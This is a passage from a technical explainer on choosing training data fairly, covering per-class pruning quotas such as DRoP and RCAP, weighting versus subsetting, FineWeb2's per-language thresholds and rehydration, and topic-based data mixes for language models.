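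The same model shows why it matters which items the developer picks. Suppose a score treats items close to the centre of their class as redundant and discards everything within 0.5 of it. That removes 68% of the easy class and 38% of the hard class, leaving them in a ratio of about 1:1.9, close to the ideal. But the best cut-off is still −0.17. Any cut-off between −0.5 and 0.5 would have classified the discarded items correctly, so removing them doesn't change the number of errors any of these cut-offs makes. The hard class therefore still has an error rate of 12.1%. Discarding the same percentages at random would give error rates of 8.9% for the easy class and 9.2% for the hard class.

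Real networks are much more complicated, but the experiments on CIFAR-100 agree with the model. In the table, every method keeps half of the images:

| How items are chosen within a class | Worst class, without DRoP's quotas | Worst class, with the quotas | Average, with the quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.1% | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Highest GraNd scores | 31.7% | 30.1% | 55.9% |
| Highest Forgetting scores | 34.0% | 34.0% | 64.8% |

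The quotas raised worst-class accuracy by 15 points with random selection but didn't help with either score. They can still help with a score in other cases. For instance, when the developer kept only 30% of the images, the quotas raised worst-class accuracy under Forgetting from 26.3% to 32.0%.

### What half the data can do

Vysogorets and colleagues also compared pruned datasets with full ones. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy:

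| | All the data | Half, chosen at random | Half, with DRoP's quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% / 84.8% | 89.6% / 80.1% | 89.5% / 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% / 35.8% | 64.8% / 30.1% | 63.7% / 45.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 61.6% / 17.8% | 53.6% / 10.0% | 51.3% / 20.0% |

In all three cases, the worst class did better with half of the data than with all of it. For CIFAR-100, Vysogorets and colleagues put the loss in average accuracy at under 6 points, though their table shows 6.3. Most of that loss comes from having less data. Training on a random half lowers accuracy by 5.2 points, so the quotas account for the other 1.1.

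The gains on the worst class are less certain than they look. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and the researchers used half of the test set to measure the error rates that determine the quotas. That left about 50 images per class for the final test, so a gain of ten points means about five more images classified correctly. The researchers averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from the small test set.

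Pruning further didn't keep helping, either. With 30% of the data left, accuracy on the worst class fell to 34.3% on CIFAR-100 and 16.2% on TinyImageNet, both slightly below the results for the full datasets.

The researchers also tested DRoP on Waterbirds, a set of images of landbirds and waterbirds in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, but only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. A model can therefore reach high average accuracy using the background alone. DRoP treated each combination of bird and background as a group and gave larger quotas to the groups with more errors. Worst-group accuracy rose substantially, to about the level of more complicated methods that train on the full dataset.

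Average accuracy dropped sharply once DRoP kept 40% of the data or less. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers calculated the average. Following earlier work, they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Landbirds on land make up 73% of that data, so a 10-point loss on that group lowers the average by 7.3 points, and DRoP removes most of the group's images. The group is only 39% of the test set, where the same loss would lower the average by 3.9 points. When the researchers counted correct answers on the test set instead, DRoP still compared well with the other pruning methods. Which average is more appropriate depends on whether the model will mostly see landbirds on land after training.

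### The same ratio, with weights

A developer could get the 1:4 ratio in the earlier example without discarding anything, by weighting each item in the easy class by 0.1 and each item in the hard class by 0.4. In theory this is better than quotas, because the weighted set has an effective sample size of about 1,470, while the quotas leave 1,000 items.

Vysogorets and colleagues tested this with CDB-W, an existing method that recalculates such weights from each class's error rate after every *epoch* (one pass through the training data). On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, CDB-W raised VGG-19's worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points, while DRoP raised it by about 9.5 points with half the images. When they pruned the data with EL2N and then applied the weights, worst-class accuracy was little better than with all the data and no weights.

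Weights may have less effect than expected partly because a large network can fit every item in its training set. If the loss on every item can approach zero, it can do so under any weights, as long as none is zero. The weights then affect the course of training more than the final model.

For a simple classifier the argument can be made precise. Let $m$ be an item's margin, which measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. Once the model classifies an item confidently and correctly, a common loss is approximately $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

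$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 4 has the same effect as reducing the item's margin by ln 4, or about 1.4. That matters when margins are around 2, but training can keep lowering the loss by making all the margins larger, and when they reach 100, a difference of 1.4 hardly matters. In the limit, the boundary settles where it leaves the widest gap between the classes, which doesn't depend on the weights. Stopping early or penalising large coefficients keeps the margins small, so the weights keep more of their effect. Discarding items can still move the boundary in the limit, because the discarded items no longer affect where the widest gap is.

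Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured how close training gets to that limit for the last layer of a network, which is a simple classifier of this kind. After ten times the usual number of training steps, the layer still hadn't reached the widest-gap boundary. The limit therefore shows how weights can lose their effect, but it probably doesn't explain most of the difference between weights and quotas after an ordinary training run.

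Hill and colleagues also compared three ways to balance groups. *Subsetting* discards items until every group is as small as the smallest. *Upsampling* keeps every item but draws from small groups more often. *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on items from small groups. Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, but their results can differ in any single training run. They tested these methods on Waterbirds, CelebA (whether a celebrity is blond), CivilComments (whether an online comment is toxic) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another).

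With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Upweighting also failed on MultiNLI. CelebA has 71,629 training photographs of women who aren't blond and 1,387 of blond men, so balancing the groups means counting each photograph of a blond man about 52 times as much, which makes memorisation more likely. For MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra weight given to noisy examples from small groups.

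Subsetting avoided these collapses, but it can discard most of the data. Balancing the four groups in CelebA leaves 5,548 of 162,770 photographs, or 3.4%. When the researchers balanced classes instead of groups, subsetting had lower average accuracy than the other methods, which they attribute to the lack of data.

Balancing can also go wrong if the developer balances classes instead of groups. The Waterbirds dataset has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so balancing the two classes means discarding about 70% of the landbirds at random. That cuts the number of landbirds on water, already too small, from 184 to about 56. This lowered worst-group accuracy, whereas subsetting by group worked well.

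A compromise that takes less compute is to train the network on everything, then retrain only the last layer on a small, balanced set of new examples. On CelebA, a network trained with upweighted classes had very poor worst-group accuracy, but after its last layer was retrained on balanced classes, it matched the best network trained from the start. Retraining the last layer brought no real improvement unless the new examples were better balanced than the original training data. Even when only the last layer was retrained, subsetting by group beat both kinds of weighting on CelebA.

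### When equal groups or hard examples don't help

DRoP's authors tested it mainly on classes, which come with labels. Developers often don't know the groups that matter, such as birds on unusual backgrounds. One might hope that a pruning score would find them anyway, because a model that relies on backgrounds gets them wrong. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten datasets with five scores. (A *coreset* is a small subset that is meant to replace the full dataset in training.)

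EL2N found many of these items, while scores based on how typical an item looks were little better than chance at finding them on the more realistic datasets. Keeping the items with the highest EL2N scores weakened the misleading association, and keeping the easiest items strengthened it.

But a weaker association in the data didn't reliably produce a better model. These are worst-group accuracies for models trained on 40% of the data, with the classes balanced in each case:

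| | Random choice | Equal numbers from each group, as far as possible | Highest EL2N scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| UrbanCars, several misleading features | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% |

Equal quotas helped on seven of the ten datasets, often by a lot, and hurt on the other three. Hill and colleagues also saw worst-group accuracy fall on MultiNLI as the groups approached equal size. They cite work that found the best mix for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share. Equal numbers are a reasonable first guess, but other mixes are worth testing.

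In very small coresets, the choice of items within each group also mattered. Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of items from each group, choosing them at random, the easiest first or the hardest first. On Waterbirds and one version of UrbanCars, the hardest items gave similar or worse results. High difficulty scores often go to mislabelled or very unusual items, and a small subset has few ordinary items to offset them. In coresets chosen without group quotas, discarding the top-scoring 3% before selecting the hardest items prevented some of the worst failures. Sorscher and colleagues had predicted something similar in 2022. In their theory, hard examples are best when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce.

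This supports DRoP's random selection within each class, at least for small subsets. With more data, hard examples did better than random ones on several datasets, including Waterbirds.

### Redrawing the subset every epoch

DRoP chooses its subset once, and the model never sees the rest. Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, choose a new subset for every epoch instead, so an image left out of one may appear in the next. Class $j$'s share of the subset is

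$$\frac{\sqrt{p_j E_j}}{\sum_i \sqrt{p_i E_i}}$$

where $p_j$ is its share of the full dataset and $E_j$ is the total loss on its items in the previous epoch. The square root makes the quotas less extreme than DRoP's. If two classes are the same size and one has four times the loss of the other, RCAP divides 1,000 places into 333 and 667, not 200 and 800. Within each class, it is more likely to draw items with a high loss, but it caps the losses so that mislabelled items don't dominate.

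Hassan and colleagues compared RCAP with several methods, including one that draws a new random subset each epoch. Another, MetriQ, appears to be an earlier version of DRoP, and they credit it to a 2024 paper by Vysogorets and colleagues. iNaturalist is a collection of wildlife photographs whose largest group has 196,613 images and whose smallest has 381. Each cell gives worst-class accuracy, then average accuracy.

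| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 55.0% / 77.9% | 20.7% / 84.5% | 69.7% / 83.6% |
| Half: MetriQ | 54.0% / 69.5% | 0% / 71.8% | 66.0% / 84.2% |
| Half: redrawn at random | 54.0% / 76.8% | 19.3% / 84.3% | 63.0% / 81.9% |
| Half: RCAP | 55.0% / 76.9% | 24.0% / 84.4% | 66.4% / 84.3% |
| A tenth: MetriQ | 11.0% / 30.0% | 0% / 70.2% | 65.1% / 78.3% |
| A tenth: redrawn at random | 35.3% / 66.6% | 23.3% / 83.5% | 0.7% / 70.3% |
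| A tenth: RCAP | 48.3% / 70.9% | 26.0% / 83.5% | 68.5% / 83.0% |

With half of CIFAR-100, RCAP was only a point better than random redrawing, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of RCAP's advantage over MetriQ there seems to come from redrawing, which eventually shows the model most of the images. Quotas mattered much more on iNaturalist with a tenth of the data. A random tenth contains only about 38 images from the smallest group, and worst-class accuracy fell to almost nothing, whereas RCAP nearly matched the full dataset.

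Hassan and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 also casts some doubt on DRoP's most striking claim. Using half of the data with MetriQ's quotas slightly lowered worst-class accuracy, whereas DRoP reported a ten-point gain. Their network, ResNet-18, had less to gain than DRoP's VGG-19 because it already reached 55.0% on its worst class with all the data. But DRoP also reported considerable improvements with a larger network, so the stronger starting point may not fully explain the difference.

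The score of 0% on ImageNet may come from the quota formula. If the preliminary model classifies every validation image in a class correctly, then $1 - r_k$ is zero and so is the quota. DRoP would then remove the whole class, and the final model would be trained from scratch without any examples of it. This is quite likely with 1,000 classes, a strong model and a few dozen validation images per class.

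MetriQ's average accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed between half of the data (71.8%) and a tenth (70.2%), as one would expect if most of the loss came from missing classes. This explanation remains a guess, because Hassan and colleagues don't discuss it and three other methods without these quotas also scored 0%. A developer can prevent the problem by setting a minimum number of items for every class.

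## Web text: thresholds by language and shares by topic

DRoP can set a quota for each class because people have already labelled the images. Web pages lack such labels, so a developer who wants separate thresholds or quotas must first estimate each page's group. A small classifier can do this for language and topic across billions of pages with little compute. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to set thresholds by language, and *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used it to set shares by topic and format.

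FineWeb2 is a public dataset of five billion documents in more than 1,000 languages, built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. It leaves out English, which has its own dataset, FineWeb.

### One cut-off for every language

A language identifier labels each page with its most likely language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some earlier datasets used one cut-off for all languages, such as 0.7 for mC4 and 0.5 for CC-100. But scores tend to be lower for some languages, particularly those with a close relative, because the usual identifiers compare short runs of characters and related languages share many of these. A single cut-off therefore removes a larger share of pages in those languages, regardless of the pages' quality.

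FineWeb2 sets a cut-off for each language from the confidence scores of the pages labelled with that language:

$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \sigma\}\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has a cut-off of 0.85. For a language with a median of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the subtraction gives 0.25, which the rule raises to 0.3. A fixed cut-off of 0.7 would remove more than half of the second language's pages, since half of them score below 0.55.

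For real languages, the differences are just as large:

| | Removed by a cut-off of about 0.7 | FineWeb2's cut-off | Removed by FineWeb2's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3% | 0.88 | about 5% |
| Turkish | 5% | 0.88 | about 10% |
| French | about 10% | 0.82 | 12–15% |
| Hindi | 20–25% | 0.68 | 20–25% |
| Telugu | 25% | 0.70 | 25% |
| Swahili | over 70% | 0.30 | 64% |

Retention rates still range from about 95% for Arabic to 36% for Swahili because the distribution of scores has a different shape in each language. If the shapes were the same, the rule would remove the same percentage from every language that didn't hit one of the limits. The rule's threshold is above 0.7 for Arabic, Turkish and French, so the range narrowed partly because languages that had lost few pages now lose more. For Swahili, the lower limit sets the threshold. The median Swahili score is only about 0.19, so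 without that limit the rule would keep more than half of the pages.

To check the rule, Penedo and colleagues trained small models in nine languages at a range of cut-offs, each on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The rule's cut-off was in or very close to the best-scoring range for seven languages, but not for Chinese or Hindi. The evidence for any exact cut-off is weak, because scores differed by about a point between neighbouring cut-offs. For Swahili, removing 5% of the pages raised the score from 8.8% to 9.7%, but removing 10% gave only 8.7%. The best Swahili score, 11.6%, came from removing 70% of the pages, so these tests don't support a more lenient cut-off than the rule's.

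### When most of the pages are in another language

Removing 70% of the Swahili pages could help if many of them weren't in Swahili. The removal rates count pages that the identifier labelled as Swahili, and for rare languages such labels are often wrong. Let $x$ be a language's true share of the crawl, let recall be the share of its pages that the identifier recognises, and let $\text{fpr}$ be the share of all other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. The share of the labelled pages that are really in the language is then

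$$\text{precision} = \frac{x \cdot \text{recall}}{x \cdot \text{recall} + (1-x)\cdot \text{fpr}}$$

Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a given language, and the identifier correctly labels 95% of those pages and mislabels one in 10,000 of the others as that language. For every 100,000 pages, it finds an average of 0.95 real ones and adds about 10 false ones, so its precision is about 9%.

Dagbani has about a million native speakers and little presence online, yet language identification labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, most of it English and German. All of the finished FineWeb2 is only 20 terabytes. A filter that required common Dagbani words removed very little, because the word list came from Wikipedia and contained English words. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles to translate later. With a list rebuilt from cleaned Wikipedia text, the filter removed more than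 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

Penedo and colleagues added a second check for low-resource languages. They listed words that occur almost only in one language and measured how many of its documents contained none of them. About a third of the 1,900 languages they checked had more than 10% of such documents, and in those languages the filter removed them. Native speakers then labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

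| | Really in the language, before | Really in the language, after | Genuine documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 95% | 2% |
| Gilaki | 2% | 27% | 5% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 11% |

The check helped least with Moroccan Arabic, where it also removed the largest share of genuine documents. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the identifier's training data, which represented Moroccan Arabic poorly.

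A list of distinctive words also suits some languages better than others. Nigerian Pidgin has few words that English doesn't, so its list was short and the filter removed genuine Pidgin pages. The researchers re-admitted rejected documents if their web addresses contained terms like "pidgin", "naija" or the Nigerian domain ending, which recovered pages from sites such as the BBC's Pidgin service. This check takes little compute and uses evidence the filter didn't use, but it favors publishers who put the language or country in the address and would miss a Pidgin post on an international forum.

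### Adapting the other rules

FineWeb2 also uses heuristic rules like Gopher's, and many of these depend on the language. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones, and German words have more, so a limit on average word length that suits English can remove ordinary pages in other languages.

The researchers compared several methods for adjusting the limits automatically. *Quantile* sets each language's limit to remove the same share of text as the English limit removes from English. *10Tail* sets each limit to remove 10% of a reference collection in that language. *MeanStd* sets each limit the same number of standard deviations from that language's average as the English limit is from the English average. For example, if the English limit on word length is two standard deviations above the English average, the German limit is two German standard deviations above the German average.

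They trained 207 models to compare these methods. The best combination used Quantile for Gopher's quality rules, 10Tail for rules from FineWeb, such as one on lines without final punctuation, and MeanStd for rules against repetition. On the repetition rules, MeanStd ranked 2.2 on average among seven options, against 4.2 for unchanged English limits and 6.2 for no filter. For the other two groups of rules, the English limits either removed more than 75% of the data in at least one language or removed nothing, so the researchers did not train models with them.

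Quantile and 10Tail both try to equalise retention rates across languages, but for Wikipedia text rather than the crawl. A page's chance of being kept therefore depends on how far it departs from encyclopedic writing in its own language, which may affect informal writers more in some languages than in others. Some limits also stayed fixed, including Gopher's length limits, which many fashion pages failed in Lucy and colleagues' audit.

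Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, argue that FineWeb2 adapted the thresholds but kept heuristics designed around English. Informal Arabic often omits punctuation at the ends of lines, so they removed the line-ending punctuation requirement for Arabic instead of adjusting it. Changing a threshold can correct for a feature that is more or less common in another language, but it can't help if the feature is unrelated to quality in that language.

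Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than models trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, including some that the researchers had not used to design the filters. Some datasets designed for a single language did better than FineWeb2.

### Rehydration

Web pages often have many near-identical copies. The FineWeb2 pipeline groups these into clusters, keeps one document from each and records the cluster's size. After filtering, it repeats some of the remaining documents, a step its developers call *rehydration*.

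An earlier dataset, TxT360, repeated the most copied documents most often, up to ten times for those with more than 1,000 duplicates. Penedo and colleagues found that such documents tend to be worse than average. They instead grouped documents by number of copies and calculated the percentage of each group that the filters had removed. For French, this percentage was high for documents with no copies and for those with the most copies, and lower in between. Most of the other languages they examined had a similar pattern.

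Let $f(c)$ be the removal rate for documents with $c$ copies, $F$ the overall removal rate and $f_{\min}$ the lowest rate at any cluster size. The survivors with the lowest rate appear ten times, and those with a rate above $F$ appear once. If the interpolation between these points is a straight line, the number of repetitions below $F$ is

$$w(c) = 1 + 9\cdot\frac{F - f(c)}{F - f_{\min}}$$

If the overall removal rate were 50% and the lowest were 30%, documents at a cluster size with a 40% removal rate would appear 5.5 times on average.

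To measure the effect of each step, the researchers trained separate models of 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens per language. They did this for only six of the nine languages. The scores below average several kinds of test, on a scale where random guessing gets zero:

| | Language identification | Duplicates removed | Filters added | Rehydration added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
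| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

On average, removing duplicates added 0.5 points, filtering added 2.0 and rehydration added 1.4. Rehydration helped in all six languages, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if it made no difference. It also made up for some harm from the filters. In Turkish, filtering lowered the reading comprehension score from 17.8 to 15.5, and rehydration raised it to 19.5.

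The missing languages are Hindi, Telugu and Swahili, which lose the most pages at a cut-off of 0.7.

### Can repetition amplify the filter's bias?

Rehydration uses the filter's removal rate as a measure of quality, so if the filter is biased against a kind of writing, that bias can affect which documents get repeated.

The rule doesn't evaluate individual documents, so this happens only if the disfavored writing is copied more or less often than other writing. That is plausible for informal writing, since news sites republish press releases but few people republish forum posts.

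Take an invented pool, after deduplication, of 1,000 formal and 1,000 informal documents. Half of the formal ones once had copies, compared with a tenth of the informal ones. The filter keeps 80% of the formal documents and 40% of the informal ones, and ignores copying. It removes 46% of the documents that never had copies and 27% of those that did, with an overall rate of 40%. Documents that had copies therefore appear ten times and the others once:

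| | Formal | Informal | Informal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After filtering | 800 | 400 | 33% |
| After repetition | 4,400 | 760 | 15% |

Repetition more than halves the informal share remaining after filtering, even though copying is unrelated to quality in this example. A much smaller bias could have a similar effect, because the rule gives the lowest removal rate a weight of ten however small the differences are. If the filter kept 62% of the formal documents and 58% of the informal ones, the informal share would be 48% after filtering and 24% after repetition. Real data has many cluster sizes with intermediate weights, so the shift would probably be smaller.

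Some of that shift may not be a distortion. Deduplication also changes the mix, and repetition partly reverses that change. If each copied document had originally appeared five times, informal writing would have made up only 32% of the crawl before deduplication. A developer has to decide whether to use the crawl before or after deduplication as the baseline.

Penedo and colleagues have some independent evidence for their quality signal. They trained models on documents from different cluster sizes, and the results closely matched the removal rates. This suggests that the rates track usefulness on benchmarks. The researchers did not test which writers or styles gain from repetition, and they acknowledge that their benchmarks don't measure bias or diversity.

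The test would not need new models. Someone could classify documents as formal or informal and compare each style's share before filtering, after filtering and after repetition. The researchers released the unfiltered data, and their filtered data includes the cluster sizes. If the bias were large, they could calculate removal rates separately for each style. In the example, documents of the same style would then get the same weight.

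Another quality signal based on copies has a similar weakness. Alrashed and Orabona combined several public datasets and kept the documents that appeared in at least two, reasoning that independent filters are unlikely to make the same mistake. For Arabic, this selection scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for ArabicWeb24, the best single dataset. But about 94% of ArabicWeb24's documents remained after deduplication across the datasets, so most of its text was missing from the others. They conclude that agreement between datasets is good evidence of a document's quality, but that a lack of agreement doesn't count against it.

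### The topic mix hidden in a quality filter

FineWeb2's thresholds affect which documents represent each language, but they don't determine each language's share of a model's training data. Neither do MetaCLIP 2's caps for image captions. Wettig and colleagues worked on shares directly, using English text grouped by topic and format.

One study defined 24 topics for web pages, such as "Health" and "Fashion & Beauty", and 24 formats, such as "Tutorial" and "Comment Section". A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller classifier was trained to reproduce its labels and then used to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were nearly independent of each other.

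The researchers then examined two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu scores how educational a page seems, and DCLM-fasttext selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Neither has an explicit rule about topics, but both raised the shares of politics, health, science and history. FineWeb-Edu changed the topic mix more than DCLM-fasttext, which kept many more pages about entertainment and games, along with more comment sections and creative writing.

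To measure how much these shifts contributed to the filters' benefits, the researchers selected documents at random while matching each filter's mix of topics and formats. This gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on nine benchmarks and 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Much of what FineWeb-Edu scores as quality therefore seems to be topic and format.

Restoring the pool's original mix after filtering may therefore lose part of the gain, though not necessarily 84% of it. The researchers did not test FineWeb-Edu with the pool's own shares, and the value of picking the best documents within each category depends on the mix. It added 0.4 points over random choice with FineWeb-Edu's own mix and 1.6 with another.

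Selection within categories also narrows the data in ways the shares don't show. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On ordinary web text it was 12.1 for a model trained without either filter, 12.9 for one trained on random documents in FineWeb-Edu's mix, and 14.7 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu's actual selection. The mix accounted for only about 30% of the increase from 12.1 to 14.7, so restoring every topic and format to its original share could still leave most of the increase in place.

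### Shares that suit a benchmark

Wettig and colleagues looked for the shares that would produce the best results on two benchmarks, rather than shares that matched the pool or a population. The benchmarks were MMLU, which contains exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

The researchers trained 512 very small models, each on a different mix, and measured how well each one predicted the right answers. They fitted a statistical model to these results to estimate the loss for untried mixes, then searched for the mix with the lowest estimate. They did this separately for topics and formats, then multiplied each topic's share by each format's share. For example, if science should make up 20% of the data and tutorials 10%, science tutorials should make up 2%.

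They wanted to select 29 billion tokens from 200 billion, so a category could grow to at most 6.9 times its original share before its documents ran out. In their search, they capped this growth at 6.5 times. If a combination of topic and format still needed more documents than there were, they used all of them and took more from the other combinations.

To combine the shares with a quality filter, they gave each category a quota and filled it with the documents that scored highest. This is equivalent to a separate quality threshold for each category, much like FineWeb2's threshold for each language. They then trained models with a billion parameters:

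| | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, no quality filter | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Topic shares | 31.4% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Format shares | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Topic and format shares | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, topic and format shares | 34.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
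| DCLM-fasttext, topic and format shares | 33.8% | 63.1% | 56.1% |

Topic shares alone gained 2.1 points on average, the FineWeb-Edu filter alone gained 2.6, and the filter with both topic and format shares gained 4.6. No run combined a filter with topic shares but not format shares, so we can't tell how much of the combined gain comes from topics.

The largest improvement was on HellaSwag, where FineWeb-Edu alone did worse than no quality filter. This may be because the material that helps on HellaSwag differs from the material that helps on MMLU. The best mix for MMLU contained much more science, history and health, while the best for HellaSwag had more tutorials and more pages about hobbies, fashion and beauty. A filter that selects for educational pages removes some of the material that helps on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag mix also suggests that some fashion pages are useful for training,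 though not necessarily the product lists that the Gopher rules removed in Lucy and colleagues' audit.

Wettig et al. and Penedo et al. both judge their data by benchmark scores. Neither tests whether the resulting models work better or worse for particular groups of people, so the higher average score isn't evidence of fairness. A topic gets a larger share if it helps a model answer test questions, and a community whose pages don't help with those questions can end up with a smaller share. Topic and format labels wouldn't reveal this, since recipes could become more common overall while recipes from one region became rarer.

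Wettig and colleagues also warn that the shares come from relatively few runs with small models and may not carry over to larger ones.

### Two ways to combine quality with topic

Later datasets have used similar ideas at a much larger scale. Dolma 3, the training data for the open language models presented in *Olmo 3* (2025), has a main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. In *Olmix*, Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe a method for choosing such mixes and report validating it at scale for Olmo 3.

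For web text, Dolma 3 combines topic shares with a quality score that affects both whether a document appears and how often. The usual alternative is flat filtering, which keeps everything above a cut-off and repeats it equally. In *Olmo 3*'s tests, repeating better-scoring text more often beat flat filtering at every level of repetition. A developer can therefore meet a topic's quota by lowering the topic's quality threshold or by repeating its best pages. Repetition keeps the average score higher but gives the model fewer distinct pages. Any bias in the score then affects how often pages are repeated as well as which pages are selected.

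Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, adjusted filters by topic without setting topic shares. They reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion, partly with a readability formula intended for people who read English as a foreign language:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{words} + \text{words of three letters or fewer}}{\text{sentences}}$$

One filter scores how hard a document is to read and removes documents that score too high. A document of 200 words in ten sentences, with 80 short words, scores 28. Pages about science, education, technology and medicine tend to be harder to read, so a single cut-off would have removed good pages on those subjects. The researchers set the cut-off by category instead, and did the same for another filter based on how a document divides into tokens.

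Models trained on GneissWeb scored 2.73 points higher than models trained on FineWeb across 11 benchmarks, and 1.75 points higher across 20. Those figures measure the effect of the whole recipe, which also included new quality classifiers and the removal of repeated passages, so they don't show how much the category cut-offs contributed.

A cut-off for each topic also doesn't correct for differences in writing style. If the 200-word document had no full stops, a program might count it as one sentence and give it a score of 280. The filter could then remove informal medical advice because of its punctuation, even with a generous cut-off for medicine. Protecting that writing would require categories for style as well as subject.

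### How far repetition can go

Repetition is tempting when a group has too little text to fill its quota. The largest share it can reach is

$$\frac{k \cdot U}{T}$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens the group has, $k$ is the largest number of times the developer is willing to repeat them, and $T$ is the size of the whole training set. A language with 2 billion tokens in a mix the size of Dolma 3's could reach only 0.34% with ten repetitions. To reach 1%, it would have to appear about 30 times.

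Strict filtering can make even English text scarce. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a developer who wanted to train on 10 trillion would have to go through it almost eight times. Emami Gohari and colleagues kept a larger dataset because, they note, developers usually make only one or a few passes.

The evidence from 2025 supports selective repetition more than repetition in general. FineWeb2 repeated some documents up to ten times and improved results in six languages, but it repeated only documents at favorable cluster sizes and left out the three languages where scarcity was most likely to matter. *Olmo 3* also supports repeating better-scoring text more often. Neither result shows the effect of repeating all the available text in a small language 30 times, regardless of quality. Repetition also risks memorisation.

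For many languages, the more basic problem is lack of variety. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 1,226 have more than 100 documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. In 1,320 of the 1,868, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Rewriting rejected pages could add text where the filter has removed usable material, but some of these languages may have very little other text on the web. Repeating the existing text would mostly give the model more scripture and encyclopedia articles, with few examples of how people write to each other.

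## Choosing a subset under fairness constraints

When Wettig and colleagues gave each topic a quota and filled it with the highest-scoring documents, they solved a simple case of constrained selection. In general, the task is to find the $k$ items with the highest total score within limits for each group:

$$\max_{S:\,|S|=k}\ \sum_{i\in S} q_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_g \le |S\cap g| \le u_g \ \text{ for every group } g$$

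Here $q_i$ is the score of item $i$, and $\ell_g$ and $u_g$ are the minimum and maximum number of items selected from group $g$. Setting $\ell_g = u_g$ fixes the exact number.

Suppose a filter scores group A's items at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and group B's at 0.5 and 0.4. The three highest-scoring items all come from A, and their total filter score is 2.4. If at least one of the three must come from B, its 0.5 replaces A's 0.7 and the total falls by 0.2 to 2.2. Requiring a second item from B would lower the total by another 0.4, because 0.4 would replace 0.8.

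As with a quota, the lower total score means lower quality only if items with equal scores are equally useful. Suppose the filter underrates B's items by 0.3. B's best item is then worth 0.8, and the selection that includes it is worth 2.5, compared with 2.4 for the selection from A alone. If the filter underrates B's items by 0.1, the constraint lowers quality by 0.1. The constraint raises quality when the filter underrates B's items by more than 0.2, which is the drop in total score, so a developer can use that drop to judge how biased the filter would have to be for the constraint to help. The filter also has to rank B's items reasonably well among themselves, or the reserved place may go to a poor one.

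If every item belongs to exactly one group, solving the problem takes little more than sorting. The developer takes each group's best items up to its minimum, then fills the remaining places with the best items left, skipping any group that has reached its maximum. The problem gets harder when groups overlap or when an item's value depends on what else is in the selection.

### Capping shares while removing bad labels

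In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) added group limits to a filter for mislabelled data. The filter, ITLM, keeps the items on which a model has the lowest loss, because models usually fit correct labels more easily than wrong ones. But items from a small group can also have high losses. One of their datasets, COMPAS, records whether criminal defendants reoffended. The smallest of its four combinations of gender and outcome had the highest loss throughout training, so ITLM would remove the most from it.

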